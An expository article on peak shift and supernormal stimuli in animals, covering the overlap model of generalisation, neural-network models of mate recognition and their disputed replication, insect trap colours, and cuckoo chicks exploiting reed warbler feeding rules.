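The birds had earlier earned food for pecking at a colour beyond S−, and had never gone unrewarded for it in the discrimination training, yet they responded less to it than to S− itself. So they had not simply learned that one colour was good and another bad.

The contrast also affects whether the animal uses a feature at all. *Attention & Categorization* describes an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison in which some pigeons heard only a 1,000 Hz tone while earning food. Their training included no contrast that made pitch matter, and they later pecked equally at every pitch from 300 to 3,500 Hz. Pigeons that had learned to tell the 1,000 Hz tone from silence responded most near 1,000 Hz. Those that had learned to tell it from a 950 Hz tone responded to a much narrower range of pitches.

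Loudness produces a different kind of curve. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) rewarded one group of rats for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and gave another group the opposite training. In both groups, the response rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, so rats rewarded at 78 decibels responded more to even quieter noise. The bias therefore came from the direction of the contrast, since a general preference for loud noise would have shifted both groups the same way.

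Zielinski and Jakubowska (1977), in *Auditory intensity generalization after CER differentiation training*, found the same pattern with fear. They trained 32 rats to tell white noise at 50 decibels from the same noise at 70, with one of the two as the signal that made them stop seeking food. Noise more intense than this signal interrupted the rats' food-seeking more than the signal did. At the other end of the scale, noise beyond the safe level increased food-seeking more than the safe noise did. Every gradient rose or fell steadily, with no peak in the middle.

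Spence's account cannot produce these curves. If both gradients are bell curves, the difference between them falls to zero on both sides, so a noise far enough beyond S+ should get no more response than silence. Spence and Hull also had to assume the bell shape, and the theory doesn't explain why gradients for colour should have it but gradients for loudness should not.

### The overlap model

Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist, then at Stockholm University, derived both kinds of curve from a single rule. They described a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the activation of one receptor cell, rather than as a list of features such as shape or colour. They assumed that the animal already responds strongly to one such list of activations, s+, and weakly to another, s−.

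To compare two stimuli a and b, multiply their activations receptor by receptor and add up the products:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

This is the scalar product, which Ghirlanda and Enquist call the overlap. A stimulus can overlap with s+ more than s+ overlaps with itself if it activates the same receptors more strongly. By contrast, nothing can be more similar to S+ than S+ itself, so an animal that responded purely by similarity would never prefer a brighter version of it.

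The score of a new stimulus s is its overlap with s+ minus its overlap with s−:

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

A higher score means a stronger response, but the score only ranks stimuli, so a score twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice as many pecks.

Take a sense organ with two receptors, and let s+ = (0.6, 0.4) and s− = (0.4, 0.6). The overlap of s+ with itself is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Its overlap with s− is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so its score is 0.04. The table gives the same calculation for other stimuli on the straight line that runs from s− through s+:

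| Stimulus | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), which is s− | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4), which is s+ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The stimulus (0.9, 0.1) scores four times as high as s+, although the animal has never encountered it. Both stimuli produce a total activation of 1, so the higher score comes from a larger difference between the two receptors, in the direction that separated s+ from s− in training.

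The score rises all the way along the line, whatever the two training stimuli are. Any point on the line can be written as

s(x) = x s+ + (1 − x) s−

where x is 0 at s−, 1 at s+ and greater than 1 beyond s+. The score can also be rearranged as d(s) = s·(s+ − s−). Putting s(x) into this formula gives

d(s(x)) = s−·(s+ − s−) + x |s+ − s−|²

The term before the plus sign is constant, and |s+ − s−|², the squared distance between the training stimuli, is positive as long as they differ. Under this formula, the score therefore rises by the same amount for every step in x and never levels off or falls. In the example, the score is −0.04 + 0.08x, and (0.9, 0.1) lies at x = 2.5. The rise ends only at (1, 0), because receptor activation cannot go above 1 or below 0.

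The rearranged score is also a version of Seitz's rule of cue summation, with receptor activations as the cues. Each receptor's weight is its activation by s+ minus its activation by s−, which is one possible explanation of where the weights in Seitz's rule come from. A receptor that both stimuli activate equally gets a weight of zero, however important it may be in the natural object. Reward models trained on pairs of answers involve similar algebra.

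### Why colour has a peak and loudness does not

Loudness and brightness fit the straight line almost exactly. Turning up a light increases the activation of the receptors that respond to it but doesn't affect those that respond to the rest of the cage. If S+ is the brighter light, the affected receptors have positive weights and the response always rises with brightness, whereas if S+ is the dimmer light, the weights are negative and the response rises towards darkness. Huff's two groups of rats showed this pattern with noise. Ghirlanda argues in *Intensity generalisation* that the sense organs already react differently to intensity than to characteristics such as pitch or shape.

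Wavelength works differently because each photoreceptor has a wavelength to which it responds most. As a light changes from green towards yellow, some receptors become less active and others more active, while the overall level of activation stays about the same. The colours therefore follow a curve in the space of receptor activations. A straight line through the activations for two colours soon leaves this curve, and no pure colour produces the activations further along the line.

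When s− is silence or darkness, it overlaps equally little with every test stimulus, so only the overlap with s+ matters. Among stimuli of equal intensity, none can overlap with s+ more than s+ does with itself, so the peak stays at S+. When s− is a neighbouring colour, it activates many of the same receptors as s+, and subtracting its overlap moves the peak away from that colour. If the receptors are evenly spaced along the spectrum and each has a bell-shaped sensitivity curve, the overlap between two colours depends only on the distance between them and follows a bell curve. The model then reproduces Spence's subtraction, including the table of shifts above, but derives the bell shape from the receptors instead of assuming it.

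The same scoring rule can produce a limited shift or an endless rise, depending on which stimuli the experimenter can produce. The pigeon's gradient turns down because no light in the spectrum activates its receptors in the ideal combination. This suggests that controlling the receptors more freely would produce a stronger response. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a test with two white lamps. In S+, one lamp is bright and the other dim, and in S− they are reversed. The total light is the same in both, but the response should keep rising as the difference between the lamps increases beyond that of S+. They presented this as a new prediction and did not report an experiment.

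They explain the ringed plovers' preference for black spots on white in a similar way, with the egg as s+ and the sand or gravel around the nest as s−, but call this explanation provisional because nobody tested other dummies. Zebra finches are a better natural example, since they learn early in life to distinguish males from females by their parents' appearance. Males prefer a beak colour that is shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

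The contrast matters, because training on several rewarded stimuli without a close unrewarded one has a different effect. In 1957 Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons at two wavelengths. When these were 30 nm apart, the gradient had two peaks. When they were 10 nm apart, it had a single peak between them, so the birds again responded most to a colour for which they had never been rewarded, but that colour was intermediate rather than exaggerated.

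The model has trouble with some stimuli that sense organs alone cannot distinguish. Pigeons trained on a tilted line show a bell-shaped response gradient as the tilt changes, even though lines at different angles all overlap in much the same small area near their centre. The simple score also cannot represent an animal that responds to a light or a tone but not to both together, because if the receptors for each add to the score, the combination must score higher than either alone. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest applying the rule after some processing of the raw input, for instance by cells that each pool a small patch of receptors. Artificial neural networks can learn such processing but are harder to understand.

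### Is a supernormal stimulus a kind of peak shift?

Ethologists traditionally thought that inherited and learned behaviour had different mechanisms, and psychologists paid little attention to inherited behaviour. On that view, peak shift comes from training and supernormality comes from evolution, so the resemblance between them may be superficial. Ghirlanda and Enquist's 2003 review, by contrast, found no difference in principle between the two.

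The review also reports that on dimensions such as wavelength, the peak response is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus, while on intensity dimensions, some new stimuli get a considerably stronger response. This fits the overlap model and suggests that the most dramatic supernormal stimuli are likely to be found where an experimenter can add more of something.

The same explanation may cover both trained and evolved responses, because the overlap model requires only that an animal respond strongly to s+ and weakly to s−, however it came to do so. Natural selection can produce these responses just as rewards can. Individuals that respond to the wrong object leave fewer offspring, which is the equivalent of an unrewarded trial. Male graylings' increasing interest in darker models looks much like the rats' response to noise, although no one trained the butterflies.

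But similar curves don't establish a common cause. For an inherited response, nobody knows what the S− was. A biologist who sees that birds prefer large eggs can always suppose that their ancestors had to reject small objects, and could suppose a different S− to explain a different preference. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the S− and can remove it. Ghirlanda and Enquist relied mostly on psychologists' data because the animals' experience is better known there.

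There is also evidence that how an animal acquires a response can affect how that response generalises. Animals trained on a light and a tone together can respond equally strongly to the pair whether or not they first learned to respond to the light alone. But those that learned about the light first respond less to the tone on its own, an effect called blocking. The overlap model explains only part of this because it ignores the order of learning. If two learning histories that produce the same response can lead to different generalisation, an inherited response and a learned one might also generalise differently.

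Some generalisation seems to be inborn. According to *Attention & Categorization*, Riley and Leuin raised birds under light of a single wavelength, 589 nm, and trained them to peck at a disc of that colour. Although the birds had never seen another colour, they later pecked more at a disc of 569 nm than at one of 550 nm. A similar experiment with sound gave a flat gradient, meaning the birds responded about equally to the sounds tested, so birds appear to need experience for some dimensions but not others.

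Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, consider the origin of the preferences that drive the evolution of ornaments unsettled. A preference for longer tails than any male has could be built into the eye or the brain, or it could come from learning to tell suitable mates from unsuitable ones. They recommend that biologists measure responses at several points along a scale, as psychologists do. This would show whether a preference peaks or keeps rising, but not how it arose. The conclusion of the 2003 review is therefore well supported as a description of how animals respond, but is still only a good hypothesis about the cause. It is strongest where researchers can trace the contrast the animals learned, as with the zebra finches and their parents' beaks.

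### Bumblebees and people

Peak shift is not always large. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees on artificial flowers in two of six colours, labelled here A to F from green to blue. Flowers of colour C held sugar water and those of colour F held plain water. Bees that passed the training then had ten minutes on 24 flowers without sugar, four of each colour, and the researchers counted their first 20 choices.

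The bees visited B about as often as C, the rewarded colour. Their interest had spread to the side away from F, but its peak had not clearly moved past C. Lindsay and colleagues call such a lopsided gradient an area shift, as distinct from a shift of the peak itself. The distance between the training colours may partly explain this result, since F was three steps from C and Hanson's pigeons shifted less when S− was further from S+.

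Strang and Muth designed the experiment to study apparent optimism in animals. Before the test, they gave some bees an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution. These bees were more willing than the others to try D, which lies between the rewarded and unrewarded colours, as optimism would predict. They also tended to visit B less, which optimism does not explain so easily. The treat seems to have reduced the peak shift and moved the whole curve back towards S−. Training other bees on the rewarded colour alone eliminated both the peak shift and the difference between treated and untreated bees. Studies of inherited preferences lack this kind of control.

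If people notice that one category is darker than another, they can apply the rule "darker means category 1" to any new example, however unlike the training examples it is. Their accuracy then rises steadily towards the extremes. Nothing in the pigeon data suggests that pigeons do this. Lee and Livesey describe an earlier experiment by Livesey and McLaren in which people learned to tell two similar shades of green apart. People who had not noticed the difference in hue during training showed peak shift at the start of the test. As the test went on, their gradient turned into a steady rise, presumably because the wider range of colours made the rule obvious. People who had noticed the difference during training showed the steady rise from the start.

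Lee and Livesey then tried to interfere with a rule after people had learned it. Each picture contained nine circles, which were bluer and larger in one category and greener and smaller in the other. The experimenters told each person to attend to either colour or size. That feature was useful on every test trial for one group, but on only half the trials for the other, because on the rest it was fixed midway between the categories.

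In both their experiments, the group with the reliable rule showed a steady rise and the group with the unreliable rule showed peak shift. A further analysis found both patterns within the second group, depending on whether the rule had worked on the previous trial. People had evidently learned what the examples looked like as well as the rule, and relied on appearance when the rule failed. That analysis was not planned, so it is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups.

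A relational rule can produce a stronger preference for exaggeration than a simpler detector does. A pigeon's response to colour eventually drops because extreme colours no longer resemble S+, but under a rule such as "bluer", the bluest example always fits best. A steady rise in response can therefore come from the way receptors respond to intensity or from an abstract comparison, and an experimenter cannot tell which from the curve alone.

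### Comparison by ratio

A response can keep rising without rising by equal amounts. Male túngara frogs in Central America attract females with a long "whine" followed by one or more short "chucks", and females prefer calls with more chucks. According to *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males*, from UT Austin News, a team including Karin Akre and Mike Ryan tested how this preference changes as calls become more elaborate, and found that females compare the ratio of the numbers of chucks, not the difference between them. This follows Weber's law, which holds that animals and people judge the difference between two stimuli relative to the size of the stimuli. For example, anyone can see that six oranges are more than five, but hardly anyone could tell 101 from 100 at a glance.

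If attractiveness depends only on ratios, it grows with the natural logarithm of the number of chucks. A male who goes from one chuck to two gains log 2, or about 0.69. Going from five to six gains him log(6/5), or about 0.18, roughly a quarter as much. Attractiveness keeps rising with the number of chucks, so the preference has no peak, but each further chuck adds less until the female can no longer detect it.

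The steady gradients for noise contain the same effect, but the usual graphs hide it because decibels are a logarithmic scale. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that receptor activation usually rises with the logarithm of physical intensity. Going from 78 to 87 decibels multiplies a sound's power by about eight, and the next nine decibels take another eightfold increase to produce a similar change in activation. Anything that has to supply the power therefore gets diminishing returns, even where the graph shows a steady rise.

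Fringe-lipped bats hunt túngara frogs by their calls. Predation could therefore limit how elaborate the calls become, so the researchers tested the bats as well. Like the female frogs, the bats compared calls by the ratio between their numbers of chucks, so each extra chuck adds less to both the danger and the attraction. Akre concluded that predation is unlikely to limit the number of chucks and that the females' own perception does.

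## Artificial neural networks as models of animal recognition, 1993 to 2025

Nobody has a record of the contrasts that shaped an inherited preference, so in 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak simulated the animal. They used a small neural network to represent a female bird and evolved it through generations of simulated selection, which meant they knew every stimulus that had shaped its evolution.

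Enquist and Arak wanted to explain ornaments that make survival harder, such as the peacock's tail. R. A. Fisher had argued in 1930 that a preference for long tails can reinforce itself, because females who choose long-tailed males have sons who inherit the tail and attract more mates. Amotz Zahavi had argued in the 1970s that a long tail is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong male can survive with one. In both accounts, the female benefits from being choosy. Enquist and Arak proposed that the preference may start as a side effect of how she recognises her own species.

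### A bird made of squares

Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes the 1993 network in the course of rebuilding it. It has an artificial retina of 36 cells in a 6 × 6 grid. Each of these connects to ten hidden cells, and the hidden cells connect to a single output cell, which makes 370 connections, each with its own weight. In Kamo's version, a cell multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and fires with probability

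P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − h))

where *h* is the cell's threshold and *a* sets how steeply the probability rises. Enquist and Arak used a slightly different S-shaped curve. If the output cell fires, the female has accepted the male.

Each male is drawn as a few black squares on a grid. A male of the right species has a tail two squares long, and a male of the wrong species has a tail one square long. Either can appear anywhere on the grid and point in any of four directions, which gives 48 versions of the right male but only 16 of the wrong one. These counts fit a bird drawn as a cross, with one square each for the body, the head and each wing, because a cross with a one-square tail looks the same in all four directions. The female also has to reject random patterns of squares.

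Enquist and Arak set the weights with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. They published few details of it, but Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa described their own version fully in 1998. It starts with 20 networks with random weights. In each generation, every network receives 150 images: 50 of the right male, 50 of the wrong male and 50 random patterns. A network gains a point for accepting the right male and loses a point for accepting anything else. Two copies of each of the ten highest-scoring networks make up the next generation, and every weight in a copy has a one in ten chance of a small random change. The cycle runs for 10,000 generations.

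After their networks learned to tell the two males apart, Enquist and Arak tested them on new males. By Kamo's account, the average response always increased with tail length, even for tails longer than any in training. The strongest response was therefore to a male that no simulated female had ever encountered. The bias was also away from the short-tailed species, as it would be in peak shift.

The next step was to let the males evolve too. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (1993) reports that tails in the model grew longer even when this threatened the males' survival. A male with a slightly longer tail than his rivals wins more matings, even if he is no better as a mate, so tails can keep growing until the harm to survival cancels the gain in matings.

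Arak and Enquist also trained networks of this kind to tell flowers apart by petal length, and again found a bias that could affect how the signal evolves. In 1994 they argued that animals and flowers often have symmetrical or colourful patterns because recognition systems develop a bias towards such patterns as they evolve together with the signals. In the same year Rufus Johnstone reported that a preference for symmetrical males can be a by-product of selection for recognising mates.

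The birds on the grid suggest one way this could happen. A symmetrical pattern changes less than an asymmetrical one when the animal turns, so a detector that must work from every angle has to recognise 16 versions instead of 48. It could also happen through averaging. If some males have a longer left tail feather and others a longer right one, a symmetrical male lies between them, like the colour between the two wavelengths for which Kalish and Guttman rewarded their pigeons.

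### Hidden preferences

Arak and Enquist called such biases hidden preferences. The gull chicks' response to the striped rod may be another example, since chicks never encountered such a rod in nature and selection could not have corrected their response to it.

A 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares allows 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. Kamo's networks trained on 84 of them (the 48 right males, the 16 wrong ones and 20 random patterns). Selection depends only on a network's responses to those 84, so two networks that respond to them identically get the same score, even if only one would accept a male with a three-square tail. But the weights that produce the right answers for the 84 also determine the response to every other pattern, so each network has billions of responses that had no effect on whether it was selected.

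In one test, Kamo's team left four versions of the right male and one version of the wrong male out of the training. As training went on, the networks accepted the missing versions of the right male more and more often. They also accepted the missing version of the wrong male throughout, although they had learned to reject him elsewhere on the grid. This error was unrelated to exaggeration and persisted because it never lowered a network's score.

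A hidden preference can arise without any benefit, and it does no harm while the stimulus that triggers it is absent. Once a male with a longer tail appears, the preference can affect a female's choice of mate, so selection can act on it. Whether the preference then disappears depends on how much the female loses by choosing him.

Hidden preferences are not random, however. Kamo and Iwasa trained networks to accept single notes, each accompanied by its harmonics (the higher tones that sound along with almost any natural note), and to reject random noise. Each network had 37 input cells tuned a semitone apart to cover three octaves. They then tested the networks on pairs of pure tones without harmonics. Of 50 networks, 46 responded more on average to pairs that music theory counts as consonant, such as a perfect fifth, than to dissonant pairs. The training did not reward this preference, but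 the harmonics of a single note are separated by consonant intervals, so consonant pairs overlap with what the networks had learned to accept.

In a second experiment, Kamo and Iwasa trained 100 networks to accept one consonant interval, the perfect fifth, and reject one dissonant interval, the diminished fifth. Only 55 preferred other consonant intervals, which is close to chance. Training directly on an example of consonance did not produce the general preference for consonance that had appeared after training against noise.

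Some biases are instead side effects of features that are useful for other reasons. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* models the circuit with which female crickets recognise male song. In the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, neurons respond less and less to a long tone, which probably saves energy or makes recognition less sensitive to how loud the song is. This also makes the circuit favour songs in which sound fills a small share of the time, and more varied training would not necessarily remove that preference. Katydids, which are related to crickets, seem to lack this bias, perhaps because their circuit has weaker suppression or a different design.

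### The dispute over the long tail

Kamo, Kubo and Iwasa built their version to confirm the 1993 result but could not, and Kamo later called that result "completely wrong". Their networks accepted the right male 98.1% of the time and the wrong male 2.6% of the time. A male with a three-square tail did better than any other unfamiliar image, but significantly worse than the right male. The team also tested intermediate tail lengths by shading the last square grey, in case the peak had moved by less than a whole square, but the response still peaked at exactly two squares.

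An acceptance rate of 98.1% leaves little room for an increase, so this measure could miss a small supernormal effect. That limit can't explain why the longer tail did worse.

The two teams used the same arrangement of cells, so Kamo attributes the difference to training. Perhaps Enquist and Arak stopped too early, or their selection was weaker. The first suggestion fits poorly with Kamo's records, in which the response to a three-square tail fluctuated wildly but stayed below the response to the right male throughout training.

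The random patterns the networks learned to reject might have kept them from preferring exaggerated birds. The right male has one more black square than the wrong male, so a network could separate them by counting squares, and would then prefer even larger birds. Kamo's team prevented this by using random patterns of five to eight squares, which made the count useless as a cue. With random patterns of only two squares, the networks became more tolerant of extra squares and accepted a bird with two lengthened wings about as often as the right male. But no exaggerated bird did better than the right male, either with these patterns or with no random patterns at all.

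Other details of the training also affected the results. When the random patterns changed every generation, the networks still accepted about 20% of wrong males and 60% of random patterns after 10,000 generations. In another variant, each network received every image once per generation, and networks that accepted everything took over the population for a while before slowly dying out. The scoring can explain their early success. With 48 right males and 36 other images, a network that accepts everything scores 12 points, compared with zero for one that rejects everything. Under the standard scheme of 50 right males and 100 other images, a network that accepted everything would have lost 50 points.

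The long tail is also a less obvious exaggeration than a louder noise. In the overlap model, which scores a stimulus by comparing receptor activations, a bird in a fixed position would score the same with three tail squares as with two, because the third square was white in both training images. Moving and turning the birds complicates this, but a longer tail does not automatically add more of the features the network learned to respond to.

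Others had criticised the models before Kamo's team tried to repeat them. Kamo mentions two critiques from 1995. In one, N. D. Cook suspected an artefact. In the other, Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford doubted that such small networks could reveal general principles of perception. They argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They also thought that the preference for symmetry might come from how the researchers had set up the models, since real animals probably recognise a pattern at different angles by other means. They did not object to more sophisticated networks that reproduce known properties of real visual systems.

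One reply came from Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998). In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, they trained multilayer networks on tasks that animals had learned in the laboratory, then tested how the networks generalised. The networks reproduced the animals' generalisation gradients, peak shift and the effects of stimulus intensity. This resolves the doubt about whether networks can respond to exaggeration as animals do. It does not answer the objections to the bird-on-a-grid model or change the argument about symmetry.

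The 1993 claim that recognition systems are inevitably biased towards exaggerated signals is too strong, because a carefully trained network of the same design showed no such bias. The idea of hidden preferences is better supported, because it requires only that training leave most inputs untested, and Kamo's networks had untested preferences too. But the models cannot establish a general rule that these preferences favour longer tails. The broader idea has survived in a later proposal, described by Lindsay and colleagues, that aesthetic preferences reflect efficient processing in the nervous system. They note that it strongly resembles the biases in Enquist and Arak's networks.

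Kamo later worked with Ghirlanda and Enquist to compare receivers that inherit their detector with receivers that learn it. In their simulation of learning, a network with ten input cells learns to respond to a signal. It then receives both that signal and a mutant version, and the more effective of the two passes to the next generation, where a new network starts learning from scratch. Signals became more exaggerated with these learners than with networks that inherited their weights.

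*The evolution of signal form* (Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) argues that faster learning by receivers can't drive the evolution of exaggerated signals unless senders are related or meet the same receiver repeatedly. If a predator learns quickly from one distasteful insect, the benefit goes to the insects it meets later. The first insect benefits only from how the predator reacts to it at that moment, so the paper explains exaggeration by the receiver's biases instead. When recognition is inherited, receivers stop making harmful mistakes once the population can tell the signals apart, but when it is learned, every new receiver makes those mistakes again.

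### Frog networks with different ancestors

Túngara frogs offered a better test because researchers could compare the networks with real females. In a typical experiment, a female hears recorded or synthetic calls from loudspeakers and moves towards the one she prefers. In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) asked whether the frogs' biases are partly left over from ancestors that recognised different calls.

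Phelps and Ryan gave neural networks different evolutionary histories, then evolved them to recognise the call of the túngara frog. The networks all recognised the call equally well, but their responses differed when Phelps and Ryan tested them on many new sounds. Compared with the responses of female frogs, the more accurate predictions came from networks whose history was closer to the one biologists had reconstructed for the frog.

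Phelps and Ryan changed the networks' history but kept the final task the same, and found that responses to unfamiliar sounds changed in a way that they could check against animals. The bird on the grid lacked this kind of evidence. Two networks that both recognise the túngara call can respond differently to a call that neither has encountered, so performance on the familiar call is a poor guide to how a detector will respond to others. However, the frog's history is itself a reconstruction, so the match supports both the reconstruction and the claim that history matters, and can't fully separate the two.

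### Blue cloth and purple traps

Recent studies have used neural networks to explain why insects fly to objects that do not exist in nature. Biting flies such as tsetse are strongly attracted to blue cloth, which people have long used in traps to control them, yet hardly anything these flies bite is blue. One explanation for the attraction is that the cloth looks like a host animal to a fly, and another is that it looks like a shady place to rest.

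Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues (2023), in *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?*, tested both explanations with the signals that a fly's eye would send to its brain. They took 72 measurements of the light that leaves reflect and 72 of the light that fur and feathers reflect. For each, they calculated how much light each of the fly's five types of photoreceptor would catch, in the open and in woodland shade. They divided the result by the catch from an average leaf in the open, to allow for the eye's adaptation to its background, and took the logarithm:

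E = ln(catch from the object / catch from the background)

The networks received only these five numbers and had three hidden cells. Some learned to tell animals from leaves, and others to tell shaded surfaces from unshaded ones. The researchers trained 100 networks on each of 20 random selections of the data and kept the best network from each group of 100.

The shade networks correctly classified 99.8% of the examples held back from training, and the animal networks 84.7%. The researchers then tested both kinds on 11 fabrics that attract biting flies, seven of them blue, three black and one violet. In open light, between 75% and 100% of the animal networks classified each fabric as an animal. None of the shade networks classified any of them as shaded.

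Santer and colleagues tested how the animal networks worked by fixing one photoreceptor's signal at its median, so that it carried no information, and noting which classifications changed. In general, a stronger signal from blue-sensitive receptors made "animal" more likely, and a stronger signal from the green-sensitive receptor made "leaf" more likely. Leaves reflect green light most strongly, while fur and feathers have no green peak and reflect gradually more light towards the red. Light from a brown animal therefore contains a higher proportion of blue than light from a leaf, and light from blue cloth contains a higher proportion still. Like a peak-shifted stimulus, the cloth exaggerates the difference between animals and leaves without looking much like either.

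All 20 animal networks classified four of the blue fabrics as animals, although the same networks made mistakes on real fur and leaves. This doesn't establish that blue cloth is supernormal, because it counts how many networks classified the cloth as an animal, not how strongly each one responded. The networks also had only two possible outputs, "animal" and "leaf", and anything unlike a leaf tends to be classified as an animal. Fabrics that flies ignore would have been a useful comparison, but all 11 fabrics tested came from effective control devices or had proved attractive in the field.

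The networks responded to ultraviolet light differently from real flies. In field experiments, flies were most attracted to targets that reflected blue but little green or ultraviolet. The networks showed no strong tendency to reject ultraviolet. Santer and colleagues point out that neither leaves nor animals reflect much of it, so it could not help the networks tell them apart. Training therefore did not constrain how the networks responded to ultraviolet, and if real flies avoid it, the cause must be something else in their history or their eyes.

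Santer and Akanyeti (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles*, added a comparison with real trap catches. The emerald ash borer, a jewel beetle that has devastated ash trees in North America, feeds on leaves as an adult and lays its eggs on bark. Green traps catch more ash borers overall, but a larger share of those in purple traps are female. Santer and Akanyeti trained networks to tell 80 oak leaves from 80 pieces of oak bark, using simulated photoreceptor responses from three beetle species, and then tested them on trap colours. The table gives the percentage of networks that classified each trap as a leaf, first for networks with every photoreceptor type and then for those with only the blue, green and red types.

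| Photoreceptors | Purple paint | Purple plastic | Green plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chrysochroa mniszechii* | 0%, 30% | 0%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| *Chrysochroa rajah* | 5%, 5% | 5%, 70% | 100%, 100% |
| *Coraebus undatus* | 5%, 0% | 20%, 30% | 100%, 100% |

Every network classified the green trap as a leaf, and most classified the purple paint as bark. With the photoreceptors of *C. mniszechii*, none of the full networks classified the purple plastic as a leaf, but 90% of the reduced networks did. Both kinds were over 98% accurate on real leaves and bark. As with the frog networks, networks that agreed almost perfectly on the trained task disagreed on a new stimulus.

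Santer and Akanyeti did not compare the catches with the networks' answers directly. They condensed what the networks seemed to be doing into a ratio, the catch of the green receptor divided by the combined catch of the blue and red receptors:

Q_G / (Q_B + Q_R)

They then calculated this ratio for the traps in a field study that Joseph Francese and colleagues published in 2010. When they used the photoreceptors of *Coraebus undatus* in the calculation, the logarithm of the catch followed a U-shaped curve against the ratio. Female catches rose steeply as traps became more leaf-like and less steeply as they became more bark-like. The rise toward bark was weaker for males, which fits the fact that only females lay eggs on bark. The fitted curve for females is lowest at a ratio of about 0.37, close to the 0.4 that separates the green traps from the purple, blue and red ones.

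The fit is encouraging, but it partly restates the earlier finding by Francese's team that green traps catch the most beetles and purple ones catch relatively more females. A trap in a new colour would be a harder test. The calculation compares every object with an average leaf, so the leaf itself gives a catch of 1 in each receptor and a ratio of 0.5. A colour with a higher ratio would exaggerate whatever distinguishes leaves from bark. Santer and Akanyeti expect a green that excites the green receptor as much as possible, and the other two as little as possible, to catch more beetles of both sexes.

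## Brood parasites and the recognition rules of their hosts, 1970s to 2026

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave those hosts to raise the young. Their lures can improve through natural selection, unlike beetle traps, which people have to redesign. The hosts' detectors can evolve too, because a bird that raises a common cuckoo usually loses its whole brood. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports experimental evidence that cuckoos' eggs and laying habits have evolved in response to host defences, and that hosts have evolved to reject strange eggs and attack adult cuckoos.

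A host uses different detectors for eggs and chicks. It keeps or throws out eggs largely by comparing them with its own, so a parasite's egg does best when it matches the host's. Once the eggs hatch, the host has to decide how much food to bring, and a chick that gives a stronger signal may do better than one that closely copies the host's young. Common cuckoo eggs often resemble the host's, but the chicks look very different from the host's young.

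Young parasites can also match their hosts, especially by voice. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* describes cuckoo fledglings whose calls resemble those of the babbler species that raises them. Chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo imitate the begging calls of two hosts, even though they have no host chick to copy. When researchers moved these chicks between nests, their calls changed with experience, so parasites can adjust their signals to a host within one lifetime as well as over generations.

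### One chick with the voice of a brood

Soon after hatching, a common cuckoo pushes the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest. Reed warblers, small songbirds that often host cuckoos in Britain, then feed the lone cuckoo as often as they would feed four chicks of their own, and for longer. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs suggested that the cuckoo chick might be a supernormal stimulus. It is huge, begs intensely, and has a bright red gape (the inside of its open mouth).

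Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested the effect of size in a study published in 1998. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo. The warblers brought it much less food than they bring a cuckoo, and about as much as they bring one chick of their own. Size alone was therefore not enough. The calls were a more promising explanation:

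| Caller | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush chick | about 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 |

When researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, reed warblers fed it at the same rate as a cuckoo chick. The calls of a brood of reed warbler chicks had the same effect.

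Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warbler parents combine the gape area they see with the rate of calling they hear. Together, the two signals indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo chick shows less gape area than a brood does, and makes up for it by calling faster.

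If the two cues simply add, as in cue summation, it is easy to work out how much faster the cuckoo must call. Let *A* be the gape area, *C* the calling rate, and *w*_A and *w*_C their weights in the parents' response. The cuckoo gets as much food as a brood when

C_cuckoo = C_brood + (w_A / w_C)(A_brood − A_cuckoo)

Since the brood shows more gape than the single cuckoo chick, the last term is positive and the cuckoo must call faster than a whole brood, which it does. It is harder to establish how closely parents meet the chicks' demands. Kilner and her colleagues measured how begging depends on need and how feeding depends on begging. But as Kilner explained to Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, the equations for these two relationships use different units, so nobody can combine them to test whether chicks get exactly what they ask for.

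The cuckoo chick's calling is exaggerated, but the warblers bring it only as much food as they would bring a brood of their own, so the cuckoo is a supernormal stimulus only in comparison with a single chick. Kilner told Sridhar that cuckoo chicks have no special trick for extracting care and "just tap into the existing rules".

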